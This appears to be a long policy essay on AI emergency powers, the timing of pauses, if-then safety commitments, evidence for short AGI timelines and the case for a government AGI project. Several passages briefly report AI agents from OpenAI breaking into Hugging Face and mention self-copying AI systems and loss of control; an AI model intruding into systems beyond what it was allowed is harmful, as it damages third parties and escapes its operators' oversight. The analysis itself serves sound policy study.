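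The courts offer a partial check. They often refuse to decide whether an emergency is real, which they regard as a political question, but they will ask whether the president has exceeded the powers a statute gives him. The Supreme Court struck down President Biden's cancellation of more than $400 billion in student loans on that ground, and President Trump's global tariffs in February 2026. This check fails where a statute requires only a declaration. Trump's energy emergency, for example, let him waive limits on his power to direct investment under the Defense Production Act, which leaves a court with almost nothing to test his decisions against.

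Diamond's comparison of presidents' emergency orders excludes those made under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use routinely in foreign policy. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many of the remaining orders as any predecessor did in four or eight years. At that pace, he would issue six and a half times as many as in the average presidential term this century, and more than all earlier administrations since 2000 combined. The count covers executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies", so it misses emergency powers that agencies use on their own and may include orders that only mention an emergency. The difference is still too large to be explained by chance differences in wording.

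Trump declared the energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025, saying the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open, reduce environmental reviews for energy and mining projects, and attack state environmental laws. Over the same period the administration tried to block wind power, and its hostility contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity, enough for almost 10 million homes. Diamond concludes that the real purpose was to promote fossil fuels without asking Congress to change the law. A year later, Trump extended the emergency without further explanation.

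This case should worry people who want an AI emergency declared to slow development, because a president could use the same declaration to build data centres and power stations faster. A forecast that AGI is near would give him a reason to do so. The risk also grows if AI makes the presidency more powerful.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect these powers to accumulate. They argue that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons did not need rebuilding every few years, but that new digital technologies with dangerous uses will keep coming, and each could justify further controls on what people may build and publish. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about an expansion of FBI surveillance that the public came to accept. But after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a bill that would at first have criminalised all bomb-making information online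 became law only in a much narrower form.

Defenders of emergency action can reply that these are faults of open-ended powers, and that Congress could grant narrower ones. Some emergency measures also disappear too easily, as the 2023 executive order on AI did when the next administration reversed it. An emergency measure's survival seems to depend mainly on the current president's support, so people who want lasting limits on AI also have reason to prefer a statute.

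### The costs of delay and of a bad pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery. The operation might kill the patient at once, but waiting is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

His simplest model gives people alive today 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, a launch raises life expectancy when

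(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. The conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, so that they could expect 60 instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be one third.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research is making a launch less dangerous. Let m₀ be the annual death rate now (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%), and P the chance that a launch today would be catastrophic. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as P is falling, per year, by more than

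m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

This is roughly the share of people who would die each year while waiting for a launch that would have saved them. When P is 20%, it is about 1.9 percentage points a year. The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its current level | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
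| 50% | About 4 years | 3% |

The middle row has the longest delay. When safety research barely helps, waiting leads to more deaths and little benefit, and when it works quickly, a few years are enough. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own calculations.

In his fuller models, the risk falls fastest just after developers have built AGI, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their safety work. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. An emergency halt now would use up the delay before AGI exists, when each year of delay adds less safety than it would just afterwards.

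These results rest on some generous assumptions. Nobody has measured the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects, and in the models the danger comes only at launch, as if a developer could safely hold and study an AGI system until then. The models also count only the interests of people alive now. Extinction would prevent all future generations too, and Bostrom notes that when their interests are counted, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk. He warns that the analysis does not by itself imply particular policies.

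His warning about badly implemented pauses does not depend on these assumptions. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, the public may refuse a later one that is needed. Work may move to less careful countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when it ends. Enforcement may require an apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism, and a temporary measure may become permanent.

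Bostrom does not say how likely any of this is, but the July incident is a small example of a restriction that hurt the defender. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. The companies had set those limits themselves, but a government rule that keeps powerful tools from attackers could also keep them from defenders.

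Supporters of emergency action can answer that several of these failures come from poor design. A legislature that writes the rules before a crisis can leave out the military exemption and set an end date. But better drafting will not stop development from moving abroad, and stopping that would take an agreement between countries.

### Preparing now and acting on evidence

In one version of Bostrom's model, the developer does not know how dangerous its system is and tests it repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. Governments could apply the same kind of rule to the measures that Chan and colleagues want them to prepare in advance. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, calls promises to follow such rules "if-then commitments", which take the form "if a model has capability X, then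 safeguards Y must be in place".

Capability X has to be a threshold that testers can measure, such as whether a model gives real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Many companies already have such thresholds in frontier safety policies, which set out the tests they will run and the safeguards each result requires. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold. But in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Such reversals are the main argument for putting triggers into law.

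A legal trigger also needs someone to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the president decides alone, the trigger may be no better than a declaration under the National Emergencies Act. A statute could instead give the decision to a technical agency, require it to publish its reasons, and let the courts check them against the law's criteria.

The power could also have a sunset clause, which would end it on a fixed date, and a legislative renewal requirement, which would let only Congress extend it. The yearly expiry of an ordinary national emergency is a weak limit because the president can renew the emergency himself. If renewal required a majority in both chambers, a president with 34 loyal senators could no longer keep the power in force. But a deadlocked Congress could let a useful safeguard lapse during a crisis.

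China already has a general emergency system that AI triggers might fit into. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, and a 2025 national plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to generative AI and define four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase.

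| Phase | Aim | Suggested measures for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make an emergency less likely and plan for it | Capability thresholds with safeguards chosen in advance; direct channels between developers and the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Detect an emergency as soon as possible | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; watching data centres for AI systems that copy themselves |
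| Response and rescue | Contain the harm | Restricting or suspending access to the model, including inside the company |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Investigations that don't assign blame; exercises that replay past incidents |

Zhang and colleagues' main proposal concerns the first two phases. Chinese developers must register generative AI services that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. The current standard covers 31 kinds of risk, such as prohibited content and discrimination, but mostly omits catastrophic dangers. The proposal would make registration depend on a frontier safety policy and on tests for dangerous capabilities. The idea is familiar to Chinese regulators, since an early draft of the standard mentioned self-replication and biological and chemical weapons. But a survey of thirteen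 Chinese developers found that only three had published results of risk tests. A check at registration would also come too late for a model that a company uses only internally.

Some preparations need no trigger because they would be useful whenever AGI arrives. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met at the US Capitol to discuss such "no-regrets" measures. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, funded the event. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) sets out the resulting options. The government would define advanced AI by what it can do, for example whether it can automate research, and agree on warning signs. It would hire people who can test models independently, and rehearse its response to misuse and loss of control. Companies would get a secure channel for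 reporting incidents. A central hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, would combine information from different agencies without directing AI development, and the United States would coordinate more closely with its allies.

People with quite different expectations support this kind of preparation. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes 23 "low-regret" ideas from the think tank IFP for dealing with automated AI research. Clark's *Import AI 473* summarises a paper from the research organisation RAND advising the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because the path to superintelligence is uncertain. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject short timelines, also want governments to be readier to change course.

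"No-regrets" is still too strong a name for these measures. A channel for informing officials about a company's most advanced systems would also help a government that later wanted to take them over, and a coordination hub could acquire powers that its founders never intended. But these measures would be much less disruptive than a halt, and most would be easy to reverse.

### Thresholds crossed unseen

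The evidence may not appear in time, because tests can miss a dangerous model. Bostrom assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five. The developer in his example starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and considers them equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. If we ignore any improvement between tests, one pass lowers the average to about 20%, which is a large drop but still a risk that few people would call safe.

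The people who run the tests may also miss what is happening. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had identified the agent as its own, and Willison was puzzled that OpenAI had not noticed it. Testers can only look for dangers that someone has thought of, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier safety policies may work less well against the most novel threats.

One remedy is to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. A framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI sets "yellow lines", at which developers add protection and oversight, below the "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. Lower thresholds give more time, but they also produce more false alarms, and each false alarm makes officials less willing to act on the next alarm. If AI research accelerated sharply, a model could pass both lines between one test and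 the next. No trigger would then work in time, and the government would have had to act earlier, on a forecast.

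## How strong the evidence for short timelines is

Forecasts of AGI within five years draw mainly on the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and on figures for how much AI speeds up the research behind new models. Most of those figures come from the companies that develop the models.

### What a time horizon measures

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, publishes the best-known trend. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model usually finishes a task of that length several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

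As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on most of the tasks. It gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

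| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first five values come from a January update by METR (2026), which enlarged the test to 228 tasks. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Each value is also uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to over 12.

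*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of period matters because a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

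METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. The newest models also fail few of the tasks. When a model's 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, one more success or failure can change it a lot. Claude Mythos Preview may therefore be well above 16 hours, but these tasks can't be used to measure how far above.

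### From 16 hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. The table counts forward from April 2026. Its second row uses Mythos Preview's horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every 89 days | If it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 3.4 | 10 months (early 2027) | 22 months (early 2028) |
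| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 5.7 | 17 months (autumn 2027) | 37 months (spring 2029) |

The sum is easy to do, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The starting value is right. Mythos Preview's 50% figure is only a lower bound, so the first row may be too late.
- The trend continues at one of these two rates. The companies would have to keep finding enough computing power, data and new methods.
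- Each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.
- Success half the time, or four times in five, is good enough. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the fitted curve gives it a 99% chance only on tasks of about four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.
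- Month-long tasks resemble the shorter ones in METR's test, which are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check.

Fithian's finding weakens any trend that starts with GPT-4, because part of the early growth was easy. It weakens the recent trend less. The horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which is four doublings in about 14 months, all above the range where growth was easy.

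The last assumption is the weakest. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, whereas most jobs depend on context and on other people. A one-month horizon therefore would not mean that AI could do a month of an experienced employee's work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely between areas.

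### Work that is harder to check

In November 2026 METR released new results that test this weakness by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

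The training method explains some of this. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, so it works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a very wide gap even within software. By the end of 2026, it forecasts 50% horizons of years or decades on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but horizons of hours or days at 90% reliability.

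The sceptics also have data from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. He finds that real tasks are messier than METR's and that the ones AI completes are much shorter. Between June and October, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

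This is probably the best evidence against short timelines, but it has problems. The companies report these figures themselves, and four months is a short time to judge a trend. Staff may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

### AI doing AI research

Timelines could be short even if AI remains poor at most jobs, as long as it becomes good at AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic defined the category and used its own models to do the rating. In August the company had publicly estimated that AI sped up its research by a total factor of less than 2.

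The two statements are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work, unless it also helped people do the rest faster.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) largely supersedes the company's August statement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main result is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes around 80% of it to AI.

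| Figure | Who produced it | How far outsiders have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of research work (August) | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | No published outside check |
| Staff are about 12 times as productive with AI (October) | Anthropic employees, in informal polls | METR calls the polls very weak evidence |
| Research is faster by a factor of less than 2 (August) | Anthropic | METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version |
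| Benchmark scores rise 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, using Anthropic's scores and index | METR saw the data, but most of it is not public |
| Overall pace is about 2 times as fast (range 1.3 to 3) | METR's judgement | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys, citing small samples, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed. Even an accurate answer would be weak evidence of how much faster the whole company works, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

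The estimate of about 2 is much better evidence than the polls, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agrees with many of the conclusions. He defends the redactions by saying that the details would help other developers go faster. METR adds that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

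The episode also shows that a company can pass a threshold before anyone outside knows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of its August report that it might already have exceeded the factor of 2. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That judgement became public in November, nearly four months later.

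A doubling of pace is still well short of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the feedback loops through which better AI produces better AI. Whether the gains die out or keep growing depends on the product of the elasticities around a loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 4% after one round of the loop, the next round adds 1.6%, and the gains die out at about 17% in total. If the 10% improvement led to a further 12% instead, each round would be larger than the last and progress would keep accelerating.

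In September they roughly calculated that the loops were below that point but getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow capability from broad capability, because AI could become very good at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. Cunningham works at METR, so this estimate and the November one are not fully independent. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding.

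Some experts had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. His estimate goes well beyond METR's findings, since Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

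### The forecasts and their definitions

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

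In a later update, the AI Futures Project relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Its preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo puts the present speed-up at 2 times and the level for an Automated Coder at 20 times, and assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. That figure would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the true speed-up today is only 1.2 times, the same calculation gives 33 months. The doubling time rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, which the group admits are probably biased. These forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

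The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks a panel of AI experts about a more demanding system. To count as AGI, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on such questions, gave 2047.

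The panel's median of 2050 is conditional. Multiplying its forecasts by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only in the late 2050s.

Metaculus runs two questions on when AGI will arrive. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass a short list of tests, and October 2032 for a system that must also complete tasks such as assembling a model car. AI Impacts asked published AI researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Bengio took his figures on extinction from the same survey.

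A Cybernews survey defined AGI more loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of the survey's 103 respondents think AGI already exists, and another 44% expect it within five years. Over half nevertheless think it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

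| Source | What has to exist | Median date | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | AI that can replace a leading AI company's software engineers | Mid-2028 | Over 50% |
| Metaculus, easier question | A system that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 | Over 50% |
| Metaculus, harder question | A system that passes harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 | A little under 50% |
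| AI Impacts | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 | About 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | About 8% |

The last two percentages are rough interpolations that assume the probability is spread evenly between the dates for which each source gives a figure.

### Definition or belief

Differences in definition account for some of the spread. The two Metaculus questions were put to much the same people, but their medians are four years apart. The gap was larger in the AI Impacts survey, where the median was 2047 for when machines could do every task better than humans and 2116 for when they could fully automate every occupation. Those two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording.

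The gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel, however, is mostly a disagreement about how far skill at coding will carry over to other work and how much AI will speed up its own development. Their definitions differ too little to explain it. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which requires more skill than the panel's definition does. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, and thinks the more skilled system is quite unlikely to take more than five further years. The panel's definition adds a cost limit and a vote, which might account for a few years of the gap but not for two decades.

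Some of that disagreement is only a matter of intuition. Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same definitions and the same model, but in a discussion published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland says their biggest disagreement is probably a "pure vibes-level difference" over what progress in coding agents implies.

Company heads have also changed their forecasts without changing their definition of AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 that it was two to three years away. He has also acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments pay attention.

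Faster forecasts of AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, experts somewhat slower and company leaders only slightly faster. In a 2024 survey, AI researchers did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that AI had solved such a problem, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed the solution.

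The expert panel shows the same bias. Its median expert gave AI a 50% chance of completing 8-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. When the survey opened, the best score was 1.5 hours, so even the slow trend, which doubles every 196 days, would have reached 8 hours in 2027. The experts were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown. Within weeks, Mythos Preview had doubled the best score.

That is a good reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but it doesn't show how much earlier. The forecasts that proved too slow were mainly about benchmarks. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

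### How much probability emergency action needs

The sources' estimates of the chance of AGI within the next five years range from about 8% to well over half, though the high figures are for easier milestones than full AGI. The case for emergency action does not depend on the high figures if the measure is cheap. With the illustrative numbers used earlier (a 5% chance of catastrophe if AGI finds governments unprepared, a measure that removes a tenth of that risk, and a loss of $100 trillion), an 8% chance of AGI justifies spending up to $40 billion. That is far more than reporting rules, independent testing or emergency planning would cost. A government that prepared for the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving would plan for about 2032 using the panel's figures, or 2027 using AI Impacts' figures.

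The case for expensive measures depends more on which forecast is right. At 60%, the same calculation justifies spending up to $300 billion, so a long halt or a forced merger of the leading companies could be worthwhile on the AI Futures Project's forecast but far too costly on the panel's. Anyone who proposes such a measure needs to show why the faster forecasters are right, or why catastrophe is more likely or the measure more effective than the calculation assumes. On the "normal technology" view, even if the early date is correct, there may be time to respond to some of the harms.

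Several results could narrow the disagreement within a year or two. People with long timelines should shorten them if METR's staff start to find AI-designed evaluations useful, if the horizon on OpenAI's internal work begins to grow as fast as the benchmark trend, or if outside evaluators find a lasting doubling of pace at a second company and can publish their evidence. People with short timelines should lengthen them if Anthropic's pace falls back towards its old rate while its models do more of the research, or if benchmark horizons reach months without a matching improvement on real work. The Automated Coder offers a fairly clear test, because if the leading companies still depend on human software engineers at the end of 2029, most of the AI Futures Project's medians will have been too early. By contrast, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without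 defining AGI, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score that prediction.

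## The national-security case for a government AGI project

A government that believes AGI is only a few years away could try to build it itself. People who recommend this mainly cite national security. They expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI and to bring overwhelming military power. They doubt that private companies can protect such a system from foreign spies, or that a company should command it.

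Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*. He takes as his model the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, and dwells on its slow start. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, but colleagues mocked his appeals for secrecy. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed a committee, which gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. In 1941 the committee ignored for months a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The full effort began that December, once most of the scientists believed in it.

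Aschenbrenner expects AGI to follow a similar path. He thinks scientists, executives and officials will gradually agree that it is close, and then some event will push the government to act, perhaps a frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading companies. Writing in June 2024, he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre in about 2026 or 2027 and that a project would be under way some time between late 2026 and 2028, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He expected the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence in 2030.

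### Theft, command and the lead

Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft is almost enough by itself to justify a government project. Stealing the weights of the best American model would immediately end the American lead and make the developer's safety precautions irrelevant, because the thief could run the model without them. He doubts that a private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. That defence would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, limits on their freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centres.

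Independent sources support the claim that companies are vulnerable. RAND grades the security of model weights on five levels. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had yet reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a leading state requires level four or five. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that this may be impossible without government assistance.

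However, intelligence agencies could vet a private company's staff and help guard its buildings, which is a much smaller step than a government project. As Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, a state project would also be vulnerable, since Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project. The risk of theft is a good reason for the state to help protect the weights, but a weaker reason for it to run the research.

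Aschenbrenner's second reason is that democracies put elected governments in charge of their armed forces, and he thinks superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon of all. A chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government, and an unvetted employee might misuse it unnoticed. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, constitutional checks and officers who refuse illegal orders more than AI companies' special governance structures, which he says collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Ackerman reaches a similar conclusion from the left.

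The comparison with nuclear weapons does not fit Aschenbrenner's own design well. Private companies make components for these weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, and he admits that his joint venture would be unusually private by that standard. He also wants more oversight than the Manhattan Project had. Congress did not know about that project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of this one. The argument from command still depends on the government itself obeying the law, and whether it would is the central question about authoritarian misuse.

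His third reason is that a merged project would have a larger lead, which it could use to work on safety. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it stops for three months to investigate a warning sign, the American rival overtakes it. If the American companies merged, their nearest competitor would be Chinese, and the project could stop for up to nine months without losing first place. These figures are invented, and a theft of the model weights would erase both leads.

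Ordinary regulation could also make American companies stop at the same time, but Aschenbrenner thinks it would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. Officials might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the weights. He is not confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks startups would do worse.

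### Official and commercial support

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The commission spoke openly of racing, while Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the project can slow down. A month after the recommendation, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea of a government project had not yet changed policy much. Most politicians wanted to keep a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

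During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Futurism reported Sam Altman's remark that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Altman said he had held this view for a long time, but that such a project did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. The journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman did not want the government to nationalise the companies, at least for now. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned that companies which threatened white-collar jobs and also snubbed the military would bring nationalisation on themselves.

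### The prediction by December 2026

The period in which Aschenbrenner expected a government project to start had only just begun by December 2026, so the record so far covers the steps he expected to lead up to it.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close | Many company heads say so, but expert forecasts still differ by decades |
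| AI gives a frightening demonstration | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude models found a new attack on encryption |
| China's infiltration of the companies comes to light | The Justice Department formed a task force against foreign interference, which doesn't show that anyone found spies |
| National security officials become heavily involved | The Director of National Intelligence chairs a new AI task force |
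| The companies merge and Congress spends trillions | The leading companies still compete, and their calls for binding limits have produced no new law |

He was closest to right about the alarm among insiders. In November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. The attack on encryption needs an impractical amount of computing power, so it is less alarming than it sounds, but cryptographers still formed an emergency group to review it.

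Washington has responded by setting up committees rather than a government AGI project. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its members include the defence secretary, and one of its questions is whether companies should have to report security breaches to the government. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department unit meant to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. In June Trump also said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

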